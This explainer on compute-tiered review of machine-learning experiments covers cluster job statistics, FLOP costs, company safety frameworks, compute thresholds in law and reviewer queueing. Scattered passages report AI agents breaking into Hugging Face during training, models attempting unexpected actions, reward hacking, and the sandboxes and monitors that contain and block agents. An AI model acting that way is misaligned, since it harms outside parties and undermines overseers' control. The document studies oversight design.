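# Compute-tiered review of machine learning experiments

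## What is compute-tiered review of machine learning experiments?

Compute-tiered review is a way of deciding which machine learning experiments a second person must review before they start. A laboratory sorts its planned experiments mainly by compute, the total amount of calculation each one needs. Small experiments start at once, and large ones wait for review. Fuller versions of the scheme also require review for other reasons, such as an untried method or a starting model with dangerous abilities. Governments already use compute to decide which models to regulate, and some companies review particular kinds of training. However, no laboratory appears to have published a rule under which compute alone decides whether an individual experiment needs approval.

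Compute-tiered review responds to the large number of experiments that machine learning researchers run. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two clusters (large groups of linked servers) that Meta's researchers share. Over 11 months, the researchers ran 4 million jobs, about 7,200 a day on one cluster and 4,400 a day on the other. More than 90% of the jobs used less than one server, and together they used less than 10% of the time on GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller.

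Other clusters show the same skew. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) followed a single Japanese project that adapted language models for medical use on 800 dedicated GPUs. Jobs that ran on one server made up 76.9% of the total and took 1.8% of GPU time, while the 3.3% that ran on 17 or more servers took 73.3%. On the cluster in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), users requested a single GPU for 95% of jobs. None of these is the main training cluster of a leading laboratory today, so the figures are a better guide to the shape of the distribution than to its size.

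Most jobs in the Japanese project finished within tens of minutes. If each one had needed approval, even a same-day answer would often have taken longer than the job.

### Runs, experiments and reviews

A run is one execution of a training, fine-tuning or evaluation task. The software that assigns a cluster's machines may record one run as several jobs, because hardware failures and more urgent work interrupt long training. Kokolis and colleagues counted 4 million individual jobs, but they grouped the jobs of each training task to measure how much of its time was productive. A reviewer needs a similar record of runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its GPU-hours and details such as the user, the model and the data. The log is meant to let outsiders verify a slowdown of AI development, but it would also show which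 runs took place.

An experiment is one or more runs that answer a single research question, and one question can take many runs. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021), a paper from the Vector Institute in Canada, describes usage records in which users submitted batches of single-GPU jobs within a minute. The jobs had nearly identical names that differed only in a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model changes at each step. Seven of the 11 frequent users interviewed said that repetitive jobs like these made up more than half of their work. It therefore matters whether a rule applies to each run or to the whole experiment, because a hundred runs may each look trivial but together use enough compute that a laboratory would want to examine them.

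Review means that someone other than the author examines a planned experiment and has the power to change or stop it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for its most advanced training runs are one example. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument. Senior leaders then read the argument, and each of them can veto the run. The examination also has to be real, so a colleague who approves code that nobody has read has not reviewed it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that human approval means little if the approver does not understand the system, and it reports a marked fall in the rate of human review comments on open-source AI research projects.

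A tier is a class of experiments that get the same level of review. A threshold is the value of a measure, such as compute, at which an experiment moves into a higher tier. A trigger is any fact that moves an experiment up a tier, whether numerical, such as using more than a certain amount of compute, or not, such as letting the model execute code.

Thresholds have to be based on planned compute, which is usually higher than what a run ends up using. In the Japanese project, jobs that users cancelled by hand took 73.5% of GPU time. Teams commonly set a generous maximum length for a run and stop it once the model no longer improves.

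### The FLOP scale

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions. A run's compute is the total number of FLOP it performs. Hardware makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a conversion for the Nvidia A100, a common GPU of the early 2020s. It can do 312 trillion FLOP per second, so in a week it does 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it never idles.

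Chips run well below their peak speed in real training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a newer GPU with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second achieves 15% to 35% of that peak in the first, largest stage of training, and that it costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. The lower four rows of this table use 25% and $2 per hour.

| Compute | Hardware that would do it | Rough cost |
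|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^15 FLOP | A laptop for an hour, at 10^12 FLOP per second | Negligible |
| 2 × 10^20 FLOP | One A100 for a week at full speed | A few hundred dollars |
| 10^21 FLOP | One server with eight newer GPUs for six days | $2,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 such servers for six days | $220,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 such servers for two months | $22 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 such servers for two months | $220 million |

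Heim and Koessler estimate about a third of these costs for the last two rows, $7 million and $70 million. They assume a rental price they call rather optimistic, and their figures imply much busier chips. The order of magnitude matters more here than the exact cost. Each step from 10^21 to 10^23 to 10^25 is a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI compute, says OpenAI increased compute by roughly the same factor with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

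The last two rows are also legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds apply to whole models, so they don't cover most of a laboratory's research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of money, and experiments waste more GPU time than final runs do, so their share of actual FLOP is probably lower.

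### What a run does to a model

Two runs with the same FLOP count can do very different things, and review schemes treat them differently for that reason.

Pre-training is the first large stage. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. At full scale this takes months of planning and dedicated hardware, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), so there is time for a review. At small scale it produces a weak model.

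Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller, more selective dataset. The run starts with whatever the base model could already do. Heim and Koessler found that, as of 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and up to about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Each task with its automatic score is called an environment. The model acts while it trains, often with tools, and it may find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning make up most of post-training, which is all training after the first large run.

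Evaluation tests a model without changing its parameters. It usually takes little compute, and in the Japanese project it was among the tasks that ran on one or two servers. Evaluation does not count toward a threshold on training compute, even when the model being tested can browse, write programs and run them.

### Grounds for a closer look

Compute is the most convenient basis for tiers, since companies already track it closely to manage costs. The clearest written proposal for compute-based tiers is *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), a submission to the task force planning a US facility that would give academics access to computing power. Under this scheme, projects with small allocations would face few or no requirements. Researchers might have to submit a short description of their plans and sign a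 code of conduct, with spot checks that they used the compute as described. Projects with large allocations would face an extended review, publication policies, and perhaps outside audits. The proposal applies to whole projects, so a laboratory would have to adapt it to review single experiments.

Novelty is a second reason for closer review. If a laboratory has trained fifty models by the same recipe, the fifty-first is unlikely to surprise anyone, but a reviewer has no earlier case to go by when the architecture (the arrangement of a model's parameters) or training method is untried. A model's abilities can also be novel. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a compulsory testing period for any model that is substantially more capable than the last one to complete the period, with an exemption for models below a minimum level of ability.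 That proposal concerns the use of models inside a company, but the same trigger would work just as well for experiments.

The remaining ground for review is capability risk, the harm that the model in the experiment could do or help someone else do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement depends on the kind of training and the strength of the model, and has no FLOP threshold. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines leave out deployment, though by November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The draft in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which the evaluation group METR wrote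 for developers behind the leaders, starts with light preliminary tests and keeps heavier measures for models at the frontier.

### The proportionality argument

Compute-tiered review exempts most experiments from full review because review takes the reviewer's time and delays the researcher. If a small share of experiments carries most of the possible harm, and an easy measurement can identify those experiments before the work starts, a laboratory prevents more harm by reviewing them carefully than by glancing at everything. The rest need a record and an occasional spot check.

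Heim and Koessler make a version of this argument for the regulation of whole models. They call compute an "initial filter" and a crude proxy for risk. They argue that it can justify a light requirement, such as a notification or an evaluation, but that stricter requirements should wait for better evidence, such as the results of that evaluation. They add that compute tracks money, so a compute threshold puts the burden on those who can afford it. Similarly, within a laboratory, a day's delay matters little for a run that took months to plan but a great deal for a ten-minute test.

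The weak point of compute-tiered review is its assumption that harm is concentrated in the experiments that use the most compute. The cluster records show that a few jobs use most of the GPU time, which is good evidence that a threshold would save reviewers a lot of work but no evidence about which jobs are dangerous. Someone who doubts the assumption can still accept tiers, but will want novelty and capability to trigger review too.

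### An invented laboratory

An example helps to show how the grounds come apart. The following laboratory is invented, and so are all its figures. In one quarter it makes 22,000 runs:

| Compute of the run | Number of runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | 20,000 | 90.9% |
| 10^21 up to 10^23 FLOP | 1,800 | 8.2% |
| 10^23 up to 10^25 FLOP | 190 | 0.9% |
| 10^25 FLOP and above | 10 | 0.05% |

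A run that falls exactly on a boundary belongs to the higher band. The 20,000 smallest runs together use less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at most a fifth of what the ten largest use. Reviewing every run would require about 340 decisions per working day, while reviewing only runs of 10^23 FLOP or more would require about three a day, or 200 in the quarter.

Four of the runs have names.

Run A tests a new architecture. It trains a model from scratch with 10^21 FLOP, about what one server does in six days.

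Run B also uses 10^21 FLOP, but it is a reinforcement learning run on the laboratory's strongest model, which can execute code during training.

Run C pre-trains a 70-billion-parameter model using 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), that is enough to train on about 700 billion tokens of text. The Japanese cluster's designers planned for a similar workload, further pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens.

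Run D uses 10^22 FLOP to distill the laboratory's strongest model into a small one, which means training the small model on the strongest model's outputs.

If the only trigger for review is a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, run C is the only one of the four reviewed, although its recipe is the most familiar. The rule counts only the FLOP of the run itself, so it treats runs A and B alike and lets both through, despite run A's novelty. If the strongest model came from one of the runs above 10^25 FLOP, run B adds less than a ten-thousandth to the compute already used to train it, yet run B is the one in which a highly capable system acts and learns from the results. Run D is harder to classify because how dangerous its small pupil becomes depends on how much of the teacher's ability it picks up, and the run's modest FLOP count does not measure that.

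## Which tiered schemes do laboratories and governments use or propose?

Most published schemes sort whole models, unlike the invented laboratory's rule, which applies to single runs. A few sort single training runs, and one proposal sorts research projects. Companies first used compute to decide when to test a model. They have since switched to measures of what a model can do, while lawmakers still use compute.

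### The compute multiples of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. In all three, a rise in effective compute determined when the company had to retest a model for dangerous abilities. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give equal capability. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer triples its compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute rises ninefold.

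OpenAI's first framework appeared on December 18, 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents. It called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's first policy called for them at every 4× increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework at every 6× increase. A hundredfold rise in effective compute would therefore have meant six further rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

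Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit of three months. It was meant to catch improvements that don't reach a 4× step in compute, such as better tools or a fine-tuning run that adds 1% to a model's compute. A few months of such improvements can change what a model is able to do.

Anthropic's original design also had a buffer of about 6× (unrelated to Google DeepMind's 6×). The company wanted its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. Since the buffer was larger than the 4× step between tests, a model that had just passed one round should not have reached the dangerous level before the next. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4× step but dropped the fixed buffer, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the time limit to six months, having found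 that the shorter limit made teams test often rather than thoroughly.

These rules set when models had to be tested, but did not require anyone to approve an experiment. A bad test result could still hold up further training, because Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### What the companies use now

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 contains no compute multiple outside its changelog. Its main triggers are four capability thresholds. The first covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers help with novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation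 plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The policy still has a time limit, in a different form. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. The report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers any internal model whose risks the company decides significantly exceed those already reported, including at least any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model internally between two reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the risks are significantly higher, and the next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. The public part of the review can therefore come after the model is already in use. The officer also approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions",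 which may well include large training runs, but the policy doesn't list which decisions are relevant.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a short section on the review a model undergoes before internal deployment for general use by staff. This review comes after most of the experiments that produced the model. The report also lists review of pull requests (proposed code changes) among the measures that can block an action during internal use. Pull request review may cover experiments, but only by examining their code.

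Anthropic's more recent review of algorithmic advances comes closer to the research itself. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a blog post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why it had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before pre-training begins. It was also assessing the safety of significant algorithmic advances, and how easily models that use them can be monitored, before incorporating them into training. This is a novelty trigger, but it seems to apply late. On this description, a small test of a new architecture would go ahead, and the assessment would come when someone wanted to use the architecture in a frontier model.

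OpenAI also dropped its compute multiple. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and the company must also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It gave this as a reason for automated tests that can keep up, but it is also a good reason not to schedule tests by compute.

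The Critical level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* matters most for experiments because it applies "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported that month that the company was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

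OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, addresses the company's legal duties separately from its Preparedness Framework. It covers the models that California and the European Union regulate, so compute helps to determine which models fall under it. OpenAI then assigns each model to a tier by ability. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

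### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

Under the safety reviews that OpenAI described in its November 2026 post, models face tighter restrictions during research than after internal deployment. During research, OpenAI has less evidence that a model will behave as intended, so it runs the model in a sandbox (a restricted software environment) inside a virtual machine, on a cluster with no live internet access. After internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the same post. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

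In the invented laboratory's compute-tiered scheme, a run below the threshold gets less scrutiny because its author expects little harm from it. OpenAI's scheme instead confines a model more tightly until it passes a review, because nobody yet knows how much harm to expect. But a review between stages doesn't decide which experiments researchers may run inside the sandbox.

The September 2026 guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs fill part of that gap. They call for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe in its setting. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. According to 卜, the document must cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how the sandbox contains it, and how monitors watch it. The training team must answer the dissent report.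 The senior leaders with a veto include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, an approved run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case. The run's senior leader answers for the safety case in their performance review. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

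The closest example of reviewing ordinary experiments is an emergency measure at OpenAI. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, it paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever a workload could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Review depended on the model's strength and what the workload allowed it to do, so a ten-minute evaluation could need review just as a month-long training run could. Compute did matter for the largest planned reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI held back while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards.

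OpenAI also monitors far more runs than it reviews. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to Help Net Security, this added compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. By October, monitoring covered all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, plus employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring can stop a run once it goes wrong, and researchers don't have to wait for approval. However, building and paying for it is harder for a smaller laboratory.

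### Thresholds in law

The European Union has two compute thresholds. The European Commission set the lower one in guidelines published in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A company that places such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

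At the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute used. If that argument fails, the company must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

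The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The exemption is limited because the duty to assess systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of its large pre-training run. A voluntary code of practice under the Act resembles the older company frameworks. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which they may define by training compute, elapsed time, stage of work or other measures.

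California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they deploy such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of the models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

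None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it starts a training run. A company that crosses a threshold must produce documentation, test the model and notify the authorities, but it can continue training while it does so.

### Proposals

Heim and Anderljung propose that the planned US research computing facility approve a project's whole compute budget before the first run, so the reviewer sees the total even if the work consists of hundreds of small jobs. A company could copy this by reviewing a team's quarterly budget. The drawback is that researchers may not yet know which experiments they will run when the reviewer sees their plan.

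METR's template for developers behind the leaders combines benchmarks with compute. A developer stays under the light rules while its models score below chosen limits on tests of general ability and of abilities linked to weapons, hacking and AI research. The template leaves these limits blank for the developer to fill in and lists reference scores from 2024 beside them. A model specially trained on chemical or biological data does not qualify for the light rules, whatever its scores. The developer uses scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance, to forecast when its models will reach the limits.

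Once a model fails any of the conditions, the developer must run a full evaluation. It must repeat the evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before training its leading model further, it must also write a safety case arguing that the next scale-up won't produce a hazardous ability without the necessary protections, and get a third party to approve it. The template thus keeps the 4× step but uses compute only to decide when to re-evaluate, and uses benchmarks to decide how strict the rules are. METR's examples of frontier models date from early 2024, so a developer who adopted the template today would need to decide whether that bar still makes sense.

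The strictest scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to an international body, which could monitor them. Smaller runs would be exempt from reporting and monitoring. Every model above the EU's 10^25 threshold took more than ten times the 10^24 limit, so the draft would end frontier training as companies now practice it.

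Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on successive thresholds and to show adequate safeguards at each one. The company suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold, but leaves the exact threshold open. Because perplexity is a property of the finished model, it would reflect a better algorithm without any adjustment.

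### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Unit reviewed | Trigger | Above the trigger | Below the trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company frameworks | Model in development | 2×, 4× or 6× effective compute, or elapsed time | New tests for dangerous abilities | Training continues | Replaced |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Model, or group of similar models | Capability thresholds; significantly greater risk in internal use | Published risk analysis, approved by executives | An internal model may go unreported | In force |
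| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Model | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment; for Critical, during development too | No extra safeguards under the framework | Rewrite announced August 2026 |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Model | Move to internal use or to release | Safety review | Model stays in its current stage | In use |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Single run | Frontier reinforcement learning | Written case, dissent report, vetoes | No safety case required | Being introduced |
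| EU, 10^23 FLOP | Model on the market | Compute and type of output | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | No duties as a general-purpose model | In force |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Model | Compute | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties of the lower threshold only | In force |
| California and New York, 10^26 | Model and its developer | Compute; revenue for the heavier duties | Public framework, incident reports | No duties under these laws | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
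| Heim and Anderljung | Project | Size of the compute allocation | Extended review, perhaps audits | Short description, code of conduct | Proposal |
| METR | Model and its next scale-up | Benchmark scores, then 4× effective compute or six months | Full evaluation, third-party approval | Cheap preliminary tests | Template |
| MIRI | Single run | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then prohibition | No report | Draft agreement |

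Only two schemes in the table classify individual runs, and they would treat the invented laboratory's four runs very differently. MIRI's proposal would require developers to report run C, the familiar pre-training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but OpenAI's guidelines don't cover it because it involves no reinforcement learning. Run B, at 10^21 FLOP, is well below MIRI's limits, although the draft would have prohibited the model it starts from. Under OpenAI's guidelines, run B would probably need a safety case because it is reinforcement learning on the laboratory's strongest model.

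Run A, the new architecture, meets no trigger before it starts in any scheme in the table. Run D, the distillation, is at the lower edge of MIRI's reporting band and meets no other trigger unless the laboratory later wants to release or widely use the small model. The statutory thresholds would affect only run C, which exceeds the EU's lower one. The laboratory would have no obligations for the experiment itself, but it would have to provide documentation if it put the model on the European market.

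### What companies have not disclosed

Large companies must have some way of deciding who gets thousands of GPUs, if only to control costs. None of the documents above describes it, so an outsider can't tell whether a safety reviewer takes part, for what size of job, or how often requests are refused. The triggers the companies do publish are also loose. OpenAI requires safety cases for "frontier" reinforcement learning, but it gives no measure for deciding whether a medium-sized run on last year's best model counts. According to 卜, the safety cases go to internal oversight bodies and auditors, and the duty to publish applies to investigations of serious incidents.

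Internal use has drawn criticism for the same reason. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployments. This complaint is only about that framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy does require reporting for some internal models.

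Outsiders may soon know more about OpenAI, which signed agreements on November 16, 2026 with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That restriction could matter a good deal here, because employees may be the main source of information about an informal approval process.

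## How much research speed does review cost, and how much does a tier save?

Review takes reviewers' working time and makes researchers wait. Working time grows in proportion to the number of reviews, and a laboratory can hire more reviewers to supply it. Waiting time depends on how busy the reviewers are, and it can be long even when they have enough hours to finish every review. Laboratories publish neither figure, but the invented laboratory gives a rough idea of how large they might be.

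### Reviewer time

Suppose a proper review takes one reviewer two working days to read the plan, check the code and question the author. The laboratory has ten reviewers, each with 60 days free for reviews in a quarter, for a total of 600 reviewer-days.

| Runs reviewed | Number | Reviewer-days needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 22,000 | 44,000 | 733 |
| 10^21 FLOP and above | 2,000 | 4,000 | 67 |
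| 10^23 FLOP and above | 200 | 400 | 7 |

Reviewing everything would take 73 times the staff the laboratory has. The ten reviewers could still look at every run if they spent about 13 minutes on each, but approval would soon become a formality. Quicker reviews don't rescue the idea either. At two hours apiece, all 22,000 runs would need 5,500 reviewer-days, nine times what is available. The 2,000 runs of 10^21 FLOP or more would then fit, at 500 reviewer-days, so the length of a review affects how low a laboratory can afford to put its threshold. (Where it should put the threshold also depends on risk.)

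With two-day reviews and a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the laboratory has 200 reviewer-days left, enough for 100 more reviews. It would need them for runs like A, the new architecture, and B, the small reinforcement learning run on the strongest model. If the novelty and capability triggers pick out more than 100 small runs a quarter, the laboratory has to hire more reviewers.

### Waiting time

Requests arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others, so a queue can form even when the reviewers have time to spare overall. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is:

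average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of reviews a team can finish in a week when it always has work. The arrival rate is the average number of requests a week. Time in the system runs from the request to the answer, including the review itself. The third column of this table shows the formula's results for a team that can finish ten reviews a week.

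| Requests per week | Capacity used | Average time, one fast reviewer | Average time, four reviewers at two days a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 0.43 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 1.19 weeks |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 2.18 weeks |

Going from 9 requests to 9.5 adds 6% more work and doubles the average time.

The formula assumes that a single reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly (many short, a few very long), and that nobody withdraws a request. Arrivals must stay below capacity, or the queue grows without limit. The last column uses the standard formula for several reviewers with the same total capacity. The two columns are close because most of the time is spent on the two-day review itself at light load, and on waiting in the queue near capacity.

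Requests probably come in bursts, for instance when a new base model becomes available, and bursts make waits longer. Waits are shorter when reviews take similar amounts of time. The exact wait in weeks is therefore less important than the sharp rise in waiting time near full capacity.

A tier speeds up review by reducing the number of requests. Going from 9 requests a week to 5 cuts the reviewers' work by 44% and the average turnaround time by 80%. Extra capacity also helps. At 9.5 requests a week, raising capacity from 10 reviews a week to 11 cuts the average turnaround from two weeks to about three working days. A laboratory that wants fast answers should therefore keep its reviewers partly idle, which may be hard to defend at budget time.

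A threshold that is too low for the staff creates a backlog instead of saving time. The invented laboratory can finish 300 two-day reviews a quarter. If it reviewed every run of 10^21 FLOP or more, it would receive 2,000 requests that quarter and leave 1,700 unreviewed.

### What a delay costs

The harm from a review delay depends on what the researcher and the hardware do in the meantime. The compute at stake is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu put the final training runs of released models at about $500 million of that. The other $4.5 billion averages roughly $12 million a day.

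The estimate is rough, partly because the total comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and so includes projections for the last quarter. Epoch also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research spending over several years. For the largest final run, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion across its range of rental prices. At the upper figure, final runs would make up more than a fifth of the total, but still less than half.

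Review would cost $12 million a day only if it left all those chips idle, and the best evidence suggests that it doesn't. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of the difference went to other models. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one week and certain reinforcement learning workloads, and OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with" substitution. If that week is typical, review mostly delays the work that needs review, and a laboratory loses the difference in value between that work and whatever replaces it. Nobody has published an estimate of that difference.

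### Agents and the number of runs

The calculations so far use a fixed number of runs, but AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, are likely to increase it. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Many were presumably writing code and never launched an experiment. But if one in a hundred started one run a day, they would add 300 runs a day, nearly as many as the invented laboratory's total of 340.

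OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. By mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its compute also grew, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

A fixed wait for approval also slows research more when agents run the experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project in which nine agents proposed and ran their own experiments for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the nine worked side by side, they finished in under four days, and a one-week wait for approval would have nearly tripled the length of the project. Human review has already become the new bottleneck for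 code at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

A compute threshold has an advantage over other triggers because a laboratory can forecast its reviewers' workload from its hardware. A run of 10^23 FLOP occupies 100 eight-GPU servers for about six days, whether a person or an agent starts it. The number of chips therefore limits how many such runs agents can start. Novelty and capability triggers don't limit the number of reviews in this way, because thousands of agents could each propose a small experiment on the strongest model.

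One option is to have software check everything and send people only the worst cases. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000. Another system looks at the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a human. This takes very little human time, but judging an agent's actions is different from judging whether someone should run the experiment.

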